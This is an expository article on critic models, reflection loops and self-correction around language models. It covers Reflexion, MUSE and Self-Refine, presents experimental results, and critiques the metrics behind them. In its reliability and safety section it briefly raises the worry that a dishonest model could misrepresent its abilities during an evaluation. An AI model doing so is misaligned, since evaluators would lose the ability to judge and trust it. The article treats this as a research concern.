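# Critic models and reflection loops around language models

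## What it means to supply a model's self-monitoring from outside

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a passage of text and generates what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its output can contain mistakes, often worded with confidence. Many systems that use an LLM therefore add a separate process that evaluates the output and determines whether the model should try again. The evaluator may be the same model with new instructions, a different model, a network that returns only a score, or an ordinary program that runs a test.

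Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The model writes one line that divides the sum of the numbers by their count. A program then calls the model again with the request and the code, and prompts it to look for faults. The model replies that an empty list would make the function divide by zero and crash. Because the reply reports a fault, the program calls the model a third time with the request, the code and the criticism, and prompts it to write a new version.

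The run that wrote the function is the *object level* of this system because it did the task. The *meta level* is whatever observes and steers the object level. Here it consists of the second run, which found the fault, and the program, which ordered the retry. *Monitoring* is information that passes from the object level to the meta level, such as a list of faults or a confidence score. *Control* is a decision that passes the other way, such as retry, revise, stop or choose.

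This vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, used it to describe how a student decides what to study and when to stop. They compared monitoring and control to the two ends of a telephone handset, one for listening and one for speaking. In their scheme, the meta level contains a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring can also exist without control, as with a time traveller who can watch history but not change it. Where control does depend on monitoring, inaccurate monitoring leads to bad decisions. Nelson and Narens cite an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but afterwards they recalled only 49% of the items. The program around the averaging function could fail similarly, by stopping because the second run detected no errors.

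### How a model comes to read its own work

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed when people use the model. A *call* is one run of the model on one input. Its *context* is the text it has to work with: the instructions, any earlier conversation or documents, and whatever the call itself has written so far. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write a call as a plain function,

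$$f(p) \rightarrow a,$$

with a prompt $p$ going in and an answer $a$ coming out. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, because the weights do not change. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because a program pastes the earlier turns into each new prompt.

So the second call in the example had no memory of writing the function. It received the code only as text that the program included in its prompt. Engineers call such a program a *scaffold*. It makes the calls, passes text between them, keeps files and counts attempts. Unless the model is retrained, the system can learn from one attempt to the next only if the scaffold passes the information along.

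A *generator* is a call that produces an output, and a *critic* is a call that judges it, whether or not the two run on the same weights. A critic may answer in words or with a score. A *reward model* is a network trained to rate an output's quality with a single number. It might give the averaging function 0.3 out of 1, which is low enough for the scaffold to reject it, but the number contains no information about empty lists, so it does little to help the generator improve its next attempt.

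The scaffold could also run the function on an empty list instead of asking a model for its opinion. Python would raise an error, which is an *outside signal*, meaning evidence that doesn't come from a model's opinion. Compiler messages, test results and the known answer to a problem are also outside signals. Researchers call it *intrinsic self-correction* when a model revises its own answer without any outside signal.

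An *external meta level* is monitoring or control that the scaffold or a separate call carries out. If a model writes a one-line function, notes that an empty list would crash it, and fixes the line, all within a single call, the monitoring and control are internal.

### Four questions to ask of any design

"External" still covers a great deal. Four questions separate one design from another:

1. Which weights do the judging?
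2. What does the judge see?
3. Does an outside signal enter?
4. Who decides on a retry, and on when to stop?

In the example, the critic used the same weights as the generator. It received the request and the finished code but no outside signal, and the scaffold started a retry because the critic had reported a fault.

Each of these answers can change independently of the others. The scaffold could send the code to another company's model and change nothing else. Or it could keep the same model and ask it for faults in the conversation where it wrote the function. The model would then see the code as its own earlier turn, possibly with the reasoning that led to it. The critic in the example instead had a *fresh context*, a new conversation in which the code did not appear as its own work.

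The scaffold could run the function on a few inputs and show the critic the results, or it could act on a failed test without consulting any model. It might stop when the critic approves the code, when the tests pass regardless of the critic's verdict, or after the third attempt whatever the outcome. It might also let the generator decide whether to change anything in response to the criticism. Monitoring would then still come from outside, but most of the control would have moved back into the call that writes the code.

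Externality can't be measured on a single scale. A critic model from another company that reads the code and gives its opinion has different weights from the model that wrote it. The original model, rereading its own code with Python's error message in its context, is less external in that sense but has better evidence. If both arrangements are called "external feedback", finding that one of them helps doesn't show which feature of it helped.

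Published taxonomies tend to conflate some of these ingredients. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a pattern called Generator-Critic, in which a system generates, criticises and revises. It lists three sources for the criticism: the same model under a different prompt, a separate model, or a tool such as a test suite or a calculator. But a separate model can read the output of a test suite, so a designer who treats these as alternatives would miss a combination that may well be better than any of them.

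Huang and Zhou are more careful about when the process stops. They call it Generator-Critic if it ends on a judgement of quality, and Self-Heal Loop if it continues until an external verifier passes. The difference matters for the averaging function. If the critic overlooks the empty list and approves the code, Generator-Critic ends with the bug in place. A test suite would catch the bug, provided somebody included an empty list in the tests.

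### The dispute over the word "metacognition"

Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking *metacognition*. AI researchers have borrowed the word, but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* that it has no clear definition for language models, and they collect several rival ones. Li and colleagues define it as the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations. Lv and colleagues define it as the assessment of whether a model knows something. Fleig-Goldstein, who prefers the term "meta-reflection", requires much more. The model has to keep up its performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, and there have to be observable signs that it did so.

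Many other authors use "metacognition" to mean just revising an answer after feedback. Liu and colleagues think this usage often fits the term's meaning in psychology only loosely, but they also take a broad view. Their survey covers both abilities in a model's weights and modules that engineers build around the model, so a paper with "metacognitive" in its title may be about either one.

In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) say the term "metacognition" is "conceptually and analytically unstable". They find it applied to prompts that borrow from psychology, confidence estimates, decisions about using tools, correction by verifiers, and agent memory like that in Reflexion, a loop that stores notes on failed attempts. Their own definition is functional and makes no claim about conscious introspection.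 It counts monitoring as metacognitive only when the result is available for later evaluation or control. A confidence score that a system prints but nothing uses would fail this test, although Nelson and Narens would still have called it monitoring.

The program around the averaging function easily passes the test, since the critic's complaint leads directly to a retry. But the system that passes includes both the model calls and the scaffold. Ji and colleagues observe that adding modules such as verifiers can change where monitoring and control take place. When a scaffold calls one model first to write and then to criticise, van Duijn and colleagues consider it debatable whether the model or the surrounding program does the self-reflecting.

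Liu and colleagues describe a related debate about whether language models engage in metacognition or only convincingly appear to. We can fix the crash on empty lists without settling that debate. The older terms "monitoring" and "control" are appealing mainly because they describe where information goes and leave open whether anything in the system knows itself.

### Reliability and safety

All these designs raise the question of whether the location of the judgement affects its reliability or its value for safety.

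Supplying a model's self-monitoring from outside could make it more or less reliable. While writing, a model has internal states that don't appear in its output, such as how narrowly it preferred one continuation to another. If those states carry information about errors and the model can use it, the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about its own state that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. A critic that sees only the finished code doesn't have this access. On the other hand, a model that missed the empty list once may miss it again, while a different model might catch it. Running the code on an empty list would expose the error.

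Deciding between these expectations takes a measure of how good a judge is, and two measures are easy to confuse. Suppose a critic scores four functions by how likely they are to be correct. It gives the two correct ones 0.9 and 0.6, and the two faulty ones 0.7 and 0.3. There are four ways to pair a correct function with a faulty one, and in three of them the correct function has the higher score (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7). The critic's *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is therefore 0.75. In general,

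$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}),$$

the chance that the score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. For a perfectly calibrated judge,

$$P(\text{right} \mid s = p) = p,$$

so that of all the functions it scores at 0.7, 70% work.

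A critic can rank outputs well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose half of a batch of functions are faulty. A critic that gives every correct function 0.99 and every faulty one 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, even though its scores for the faulty functions are far too high. If it gave every function 0.5 instead, it would be perfectly calibrated on this batch but unable to tell correct functions from faulty ones. Even the survey by Liu and colleagues lists AUROC among "typical calibration measures" in one passage, while a footnote elsewhere explains that it measures ranking quality.

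Which measure matters depends on how the scaffold uses the scores. If it only picks the best of several attempts, the scores need only rank them correctly. But a rule such as "stop once the chance of a fault is below one in ten" requires probabilities that match how often faults actually occur, or at least a threshold tuned on past cases.

AUROC also mixes skill at the task with skill at monitoring, according to the same footnote. Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of skill at the task. At a ratio of 1, confidence captures all the information in the task evidence. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cacioli in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite orders. A gap in AUROC between two systems of unequal skill is therefore weak evidence that one of them monitors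 itself better.

Safety raises considerations that neither measure captures. The critic's complaint about the empty list exists as text between two calls, so a person can read it, record it, or replace the critic that wrote it. A judgement that stays inside one network doesn't allow this by default. Liu and colleagues also worry that if a dishonest model understands its own states well, it could use that understanding to misrepresent its abilities during an evaluation. But a scaffold compensates for a model's blind spots without changing the model, so anyone who runs the same weights without the scaffold gets the blind spots back.

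## Reflexion, a loop that writes notes on its failures

Reflexion is a loop in which a language model attempts a task, is told that it failed, writes a short note on what went wrong, and tries again with the note in its context. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a lightweight alternative to reinforcement learning. The loop changes only the notes, whereas reinforcement learning gradually changes a model's weights using scores from many attempts.

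### From a failure to a note

The loop has three parts. An *Actor*, which is an LLM, does the task. An *Evaluator*, which can be an LLM or an ordinary program, scores the attempt. A *Self-Reflection model*, also an LLM, writes the notes. Trial $t$ runs as follows:

1. The Actor works on the task and leaves a trajectory $\tau_t$, a record of its actions and their results.
2. The Evaluator converts the trajectory into a score, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$, which is often just pass or fail.
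3. If the attempt passes, the loop stops. Otherwise the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note $sr_t$.
4. The scaffold adds the note to memory, resets the task, and starts trial $t+1$ with the stored notes in the Actor's prompt.

The memory usually holds one to three notes so that the prompt fits in the model's context. When the memory is full, a new note replaces the oldest one. The score and the note are both forms of monitoring. The scaffold uses the score to decide whether to retry, and the Actor uses the note in its next attempt.

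Shinn and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "go to desk 1" and reads the results. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, the Actor searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug but then planned to search for a lamp instead of using the one on that desk. It went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and wrote that it had found one. It tried twice to switch the lamp on, but nothing happened and the trial failed.

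The Self-Reflection model generated a note that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The note placed the lamp on desk 1 and included a plan to go there next time, find the lamp and then look for the mug. In the second trial, the Actor went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues describe this as the agent recognising that it had searched in the wrong order. But the Actor also took the mug first in the second trial, which succeeded. The first trial seems to have failed because the Actor tried to use the lamp from the wrong desk. The note probably helped only by giving the lamp's location. A note can apparently help the next attempt succeed even if its explanation of the failure is wrong.

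### Where the verdicts came from

ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so Reflexion needed another way to detect when an attempt had gone wrong. Shinn and colleagues tried an LLM as the judge, and also a hand-written rule that could detect a stuck agent without information about the objects in the task, such as mugs or lamps. The rule ended an attempt if the agent repeated the same action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions.

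With this rule, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. The baseline was ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate written thoughts with actions. ReAct also started over whenever the rule applied, but without notes, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, so extra attempts alone don't explain Reflexion's result.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scaffold compared each answer with the known answer and reported whether they matched exactly, so stopping the loop depended on having the answer key. On 100 questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when it had to search for the facts, and from 68% to 80% when it received the relevant passages. Shinn and colleagues also tried giving the model its last failed trajectory without a note. Adding the note raised accuracy by another 8 percentage points.

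Some of these corrections required little insight. One question was whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been in more bands. After feedback that "Pete Doherty" was incorrect, the model counted seven bands for each musician and answered "Jonny Craig".

The loop didn't always help. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving on 100 requests and its notes were unhelpful. They attributed this to the variety of searches the task demands. Reflexion also depends on the model being able to work out what to change after a failure. With starchat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, accuracy on a set of Python problems was 26% with or without Reflexion.

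### Tests that pass wrong code and fail correct code

For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests, which compare a function's output with an expected value. The scaffold discarded tests that weren't valid code, kept up to six, and ran the Actor's function on them. Running the function provides a signal from outside the model, but the expected values come from the model and may be wrong. Once a function passed, the loop submitted it, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it was correct.

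The table gives results for HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, in Python and in Rust, a language with a strict compiler. The scores are the percentage of problems solved with a single submission. The last two columns show how reliable the model's own tests were.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong solutions among those that passed | Correct solutions among those that failed |
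|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16% | 51% |

Shinn and colleagues label the last two columns "FP" and "FN", for false positives and false negatives, but these aren't the usual rates. A false positive rate is normally the share of wrong solutions that pass. The figure of 16.3% is instead

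$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{tests pass}),$$

the share of passing solutions that are wrong.

Reflexion attributes the loss on MBPP Python to these false passes. They limit what the loop can gain, because it stops at the first pass. But accepting a wrong first attempt can't push the score below the baseline, since GPT-4 alone would have submitted the same wrong function. On MBPP Rust, the share of false passes was about the same, and the score still rose by 4.5 points.

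Apart from luck in sampling, the score can fall only if the loop replaces correct functions with wrong ones. This can happen only after a correct function fails the model's tests, and on MBPP Python 59% of the functions that failed were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider these false alarms the lesser problem, because the model may identify the test as faulty and leave the code alone. The drop on MBPP suggests that the model didn't always leave correct code alone.

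### What fifty Rust problems can show

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop to find out what each contributed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 30 of them (60%). With reflection but no tests, it solved 26 (52%). With tests but no written reflection, it solved 30 again. With both, it solved 34 (68%).

Without tests, the model couldn't tell whether its code already worked. It also couldn't stop early, so it went through every round of revision and made harmful edits. Because this version lost both the test feedback and the ability to stop, the experiment can't show which loss did more damage. A version that reflected without tests but could decide to stop would help separate the two effects.

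The version without written reflection had the opposite problem. Tests and compiler errors revealed faults, and this information reached the generator, but its revisions didn't fix the faults. Shinn and colleagues conclude that a model revising difficult code needs to describe the fault in words before it tries to repair it.

This is a lot to rest on four problems, which is all that separates the full loop from GPT-4 alone. Every version worked on the same 50 problems, so the best case for Reflexion is that it solved four extra ones and lost none. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going in the same direction would be

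$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125.$$

That is too high to rule out luck. The eight-problem gap between reflection with tests and reflection without them is more convincing. If no problem was solved only without tests, the probability of such a gap by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^8 \approx 0.008$. The probability is higher if some were, and Shinn and colleagues report only totals, so we can't check. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that tests help a reflecting model than that the notes do.

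### Estimating success before acting

Reflexion evaluates an approach only after trying it. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) added a small network that estimates the chance of success beforehand. At each step, an LLM writes five possible continuations of the attempt, and the network scores each one's probability of success based on the task, the plan and the continuation. The scaffold then carries out the first action of the highest-scoring continuation.

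Valiente and Pilly trained this network on earlier Reflexion attempts. They cut each attempt into chunks of four actions with their results, and labelled every chunk with the outcome of the whole attempt. In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Once the agent held the bowl, the network scored a continuation that went to the sink at 0.87, and two that picked up the bowl again at 0.63 and 0.64. A Reflexion agent on the same task tried to pick up the bowl again and never recovered.

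The MUSE tests used 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and Mistral-7B, a small open model. After five practice episodes on each task, MUSE succeeded in 90% of test episodes, Reflexion in 51% and ReAct in 35%. The practice also raised the AUROC of MUSE's estimates, a measure of how well they rank attempts, from 0.66 to 0.93.

But even before the practice, when its estimates of competence were still fairly poor, MUSE succeeded in 84% of episodes, against 45% for Reflexion. Valiente and Pilly had also fine-tuned (further trained) its Actor on successful attempts, and its reflection model on notes that had been followed by success or failure. This training could account for much of the advantage, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the estimates added. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) also trains a model to write better reflections after a failure, but without MUSE's estimates.

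### Does it still help newer models?

The original scores are dated, since GPT-4 and its contemporaries are several generations old. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran Reflexion on three more recent open models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. They let each system build its memory over ten rounds of training tasks, then froze the memory and tested the system on different tasks. This is harder than the 2023 setting, where the notes were about the same task the agent was about to retry.

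Reflexion scored higher than ReAct in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with an average success rate of 52.9% against 40.6%. The gains were uneven, with Gemma rising from 72.7% to 98.0% on ALFWorld but only from 44.2% to 44.5% on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. All three models gained between 7 and 12 points on WebShop, where the original agent had made no progress.

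It's less clear that the written lessons caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested a memory that kept raw trajectories and retrieved similar ones for each new task, with no written lessons. It averaged 53.5%, slightly more than Reflexion. The two systems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a record of what happened can help as much as a model's interpretation of it.

Reflexion had no measurable effect on agents that control household devices. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested six models on requests that involve several devices at once. Their Evaluator was an LLM that checked for confused thoughts and repeated errors after every action, and the notes went back into the same attempt. Five of the six models scored lower with Reflexion than with a plain prompt, but every difference was within the 6.2-point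 margin of error. Each model's scores with Reflexion and ReAct differed by about a point or less. On a separate test of recovery from failures such as power cuts, Reflexion raised three models' scores and lowered three, but 25 cases are too few for these differences to mean much.

A model can also write a sensible critique and then repeat its mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to invent trick questions with a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, without copying known questions. Three LLM judges marked the results, and each model then wrote advice to itself about its failed items and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

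Yet 85% of the retries that failed did so for the same kind of reason as before, though some faults were so common that Weatherhead and colleagues would have expected 75% by chance. A plain request to replace the failed items did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and only advice that explained the failure did better on average. Models sold for their reasoning ability had no advantage. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact rates are uncertain, but much of the improvement seems to come from having a second try.

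Reasoning models already write long reflections within a single call. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, for eight such models on five mathematical benchmarks, these reflections mostly confirm the first answer and seldom correct it. A loop that reports actual failures could still give such a model information that it doesn't get from rereading its own work.

### When a wrong note stays in memory

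In the original Reflexion, a bad note couldn't do much harm because it applied to one task and soon dropped out of a memory that held at most three notes. Newer agents may keep their notes and apply them to other tasks. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory, because one wrong conclusion could influence thousands of decisions over weeks.

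Wang and colleagues tested the effect of storing guidance by comparing two versions of their system. Both wrote guidance for a task from past trajectories, but one discarded it afterwards and the other saved it for later tasks. The version that discarded its guidance did better in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, its success rate was 54.7%, compared with 26.7% for the version that saved guidance. ReAct's rate was slightly higher than the latter, at 29.3%, so the saved guidance appears to have cancelled any benefit of experience. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same benchmark, the two versions differed by only 3.3 points.

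Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. Suppose an agent stores the rule that it can heat a tomato without first picking it up. It follows the rule, fails, and records the attempt. When it later draws lessons from its records, it could infer the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

Their evidence for it is suggestive at best. They flagged a stored rule if the success rate was at least five points lower when the agent used it, then checked whether rules derived from attempts that used flagged rules were flagged more often. They were in most of the six settings, by as much as 55 points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make harmless rules look bad. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show causation, and they don't report how many rules were in each group.

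An experiment in *MemDoctor* (2026) gives more direct evidence that errors persist, though only for one model and 20 scenes. The researchers planted wrong values in the memory of a system that answers questions about conversations with images. At the end of the conversation, 80% of these errors remained, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When the model looked for the fault without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. With feedback, it mostly blamed the step that produced the answer, because the record seemed to support it. Rewriting the memory doesn't reliably remove errors either. According to *KEEPER* (2026), a wrong claim can survive when a model repeatedly rewrites its memory from the previous version.

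Wang and colleagues favour keeping only the trajectories and outcomes and writing new guidance for each task. Their system averaged 59.9% across the nine settings, the best of the designs they compared. Raw records can still pass on mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent did worse when it stored its own imperfect routes than when its memory contained the correct ones.

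*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes another remedy, which is to make the agent cite specific past events for every note. To record that a service is unreliable, for example, the agent might have to cite three occasions when the service failed. This should reduce baseless generalisations, but the note about the mug and the lamp would probably pass, because it described a real failure even though it blamed the wrong cause. The evidence against it came in the second trial, when the Actor took the mug first and succeeded, but Reflexion stops at a success and doesn't correct its notes.

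## Asking a model to correct itself without outside evidence

Reflexion got most of its verdicts from outside the model, but often there's no answer key or test. In those cases, the simplest loop is to prompt the model to find faults in its own answer and then revise it. Two papers from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about whether this works. The models they tested are about as old as Reflexion's, but the reasons for the disagreement still apply.

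### One model in three roles

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model to draft, criticise and revise. The model $M$ reads a request $x$ and writes a draft $y_0$. In each round $t$ it then writes a criticism $c_t$ of the current draft, followed by a new draft:

$$c_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, c_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, c_t).$$

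The sign $\|$ means joining texts, and the two $p$'s are prompts with worked examples. The examples show criticism that points to a specific passage and proposes a specific change. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop, the model criticized the loop as slow and proposed the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which the revised program used. The process ended after four rounds, or earlier if the criticism indicated that the draft was good enough.

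Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks. These are the scores for GPT-4, the strongest model they used:

| Task | Measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of well-named variables, judged by GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
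| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Using 20–30 given concepts in a text | Share of concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| School mathematics | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For the preference tasks, people compared a subset of the outputs without knowing which was which, and GPT-4 also served as a judge. The draft and revision scores for dialogue add up to 100 for every model tested, so they appear to be shares of a head-to-head vote. A "gain" of 49 points in dialogue means the judges preferred the revision about three times as often as the draft. Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 points, which mixes such margins with ordinary task scores.

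In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, the loop barely improved results. ChatGPT's criticism was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an external source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. The criticism misplaced the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser misapplied good criticism in only 6%.

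### Taking the answer key away

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and the same HotpotQA questions as Reflexion.

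In one version of the experiment, the loop stopped when the model's answer matched the known correct answer, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA test. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows the results after both rounds.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Known answers decide when to stop | No known answers |
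|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. The gains in the middle column were also less impressive than they look. A CommonSenseQA question has five options, so random guessing among the untried ones, with feedback after each guess, would fix half of the wrong answers within two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as the model achieved, and GPT-4's from 82% to 91%, higher than it achieved.

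In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost \$5, and the task is to work out how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered \$75. The next prompt asked it to review the answer and "find problems", which implies that there are some. The model then reported a mistake and changed its answer to a wrong one.

More neutral wording reduced the loss of accuracy for one model, GPT-4-Turbo. When asked to verify whether its answer was correct, it fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question in 200. With the same wording, Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a critic prompt that allows complaints only about specific, demonstrable errors.

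In these experiments, the model reviewed its answer as its own earlier turn in the same conversation. This could matter because *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models are less likely to fix errors in their own output than in text from outside. So the results don't rule out that the same model would judge its answer better in a separate conversation.

Huang and colleagues also objected to how Self-Refine measured one of its gains. In the task with 20–30 concepts, the first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, whereas the feedback prompt asked for the missing ones. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single call, and adding the Self-Refine loop lowered coverage to 75.1%. Much of the original gain seems to have come from stating the requirement more clearly in the feedback prompt. This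 doesn't explain the gains on the other tasks, and Huang and colleagues allow that models may be better at judging style or safety than at finding errors in reasoning.

### The same number of calls, spent on voting

A loop uses several calls per question, so comparing it with a single answer is a weak test. The scaffold could instead use those calls to generate several answers without a critic and take the most common final answer, a method called *self-consistency*.

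Huang and colleagues compared voting with *multi-agent debate*, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0%. A vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%, and a vote among only three reached 82.5%.

This experiment didn't include the single-model loop, but the paper's other results allow a rough comparison. One round of self-correction takes three calls and left GPT-3.5 at 75.1%, about 7 points below the three-answer vote. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5, but their single-answer scores differed by less than a point, which is too little to explain the gap.

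Madaan and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They sampled four unrefined drafts from ChatGPT, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. But a full Self-Refine loop can take nine calls, so the two methods didn't get the same number of calls. Voting also can't choose among dialogue replies, because it needs answers that can match exactly.

### When a second pass helps

Whether a loop helps depends on how many right answers it breaks and how many wrong ones it repairs. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right. The critic flags a right answer with probability $f$, and the revision then breaks it with probability $b$. The critic flags a wrong answer with probability $d$, and the revision then repairs it with probability $r$. If unflagged answers stay as they are, a right answer survives with probability $1 - fb$ and a wrong one becomes right with probability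 $dr$. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1 - fb) + (1 - a)\,dr.$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. The critic flags 16 of the 80 right answers ($f = 0.2$), and revision breaks 8 of those ($b = 0.5$). It also flags 8 of the 20 wrong answers ($d = 0.4$), and revision repairs 4 of those ($r = 0.5$). Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76, even though the critic is twice as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. If the critic never flagged a right answer ($f = 0$), accuracy would rise to 0.84.

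The loop helps only if it repairs more than it breaks, which means

$$fb < \frac{1-a}{a}\,dr.$$

This condition gets harder to satisfy as the model improves. At $a = 0.95$ the fraction is $0.05/0.95 = 1/19$, so $fb$ must be below $dr/19$. A loop that repairs a fifth of the wrong answers must then break fewer than one in 95 of the right ones. If the model breaks flagged right answers as often as it repairs flagged wrong ones ($b = r$), the critic has to flag wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate of right ones at 80% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%.

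An answer key flags no correct answers ($f = 0$) and every wrong one ($d = 1$), so the loop can't lower accuracy. That is why Huang and colleagues saw gains with the key, and why those gains showed little about the model's own judgement. A critic that approves everything ($f = 0$, $d = 0$) changes nothing. ChatGPT came close to this on Self-Refine's mathematics problems.

If the rates stay the same, further rounds move accuracy towards

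$$a^* = \frac{dr}{dr + fb}.$$

In the example this is 0.2/0.3, or about 67%, so a second round would leave accuracy lower than the first did. If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, accuracy climbs towards 100%, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also derives. In practice the rates are unlikely to stay constant, because the easy repairs come first.

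Flagging and repairing also aren't always separate steps. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected errors at a higher rate than a DeepSeek model. Many experiments reveal only the products $fb$ and $dr$.

### Counting repairs and damage

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured those products for 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Besides GSM8K, the tests used BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks what causes follow from given correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The general conclusion from 2023 therefore no longer holds for reasoning tasks, but a second pass still carries a substantial risk of lowering accuracy.

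Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. At a starting accuracy of 80%, the same two rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. The 17.4% starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since the same model solved 46% of a harder set of problems in another study, described below. Zhang found that token limits and the way a program extracts answers can change the measured results, so some of the apparent corrections may just be answers that the model failed to finish or format on its first pass.

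Models trained for long reasoning gave mixed results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K and changed only 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92% accuracy, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong. About half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so this doesn't show how it would do if it could finish reasoning.

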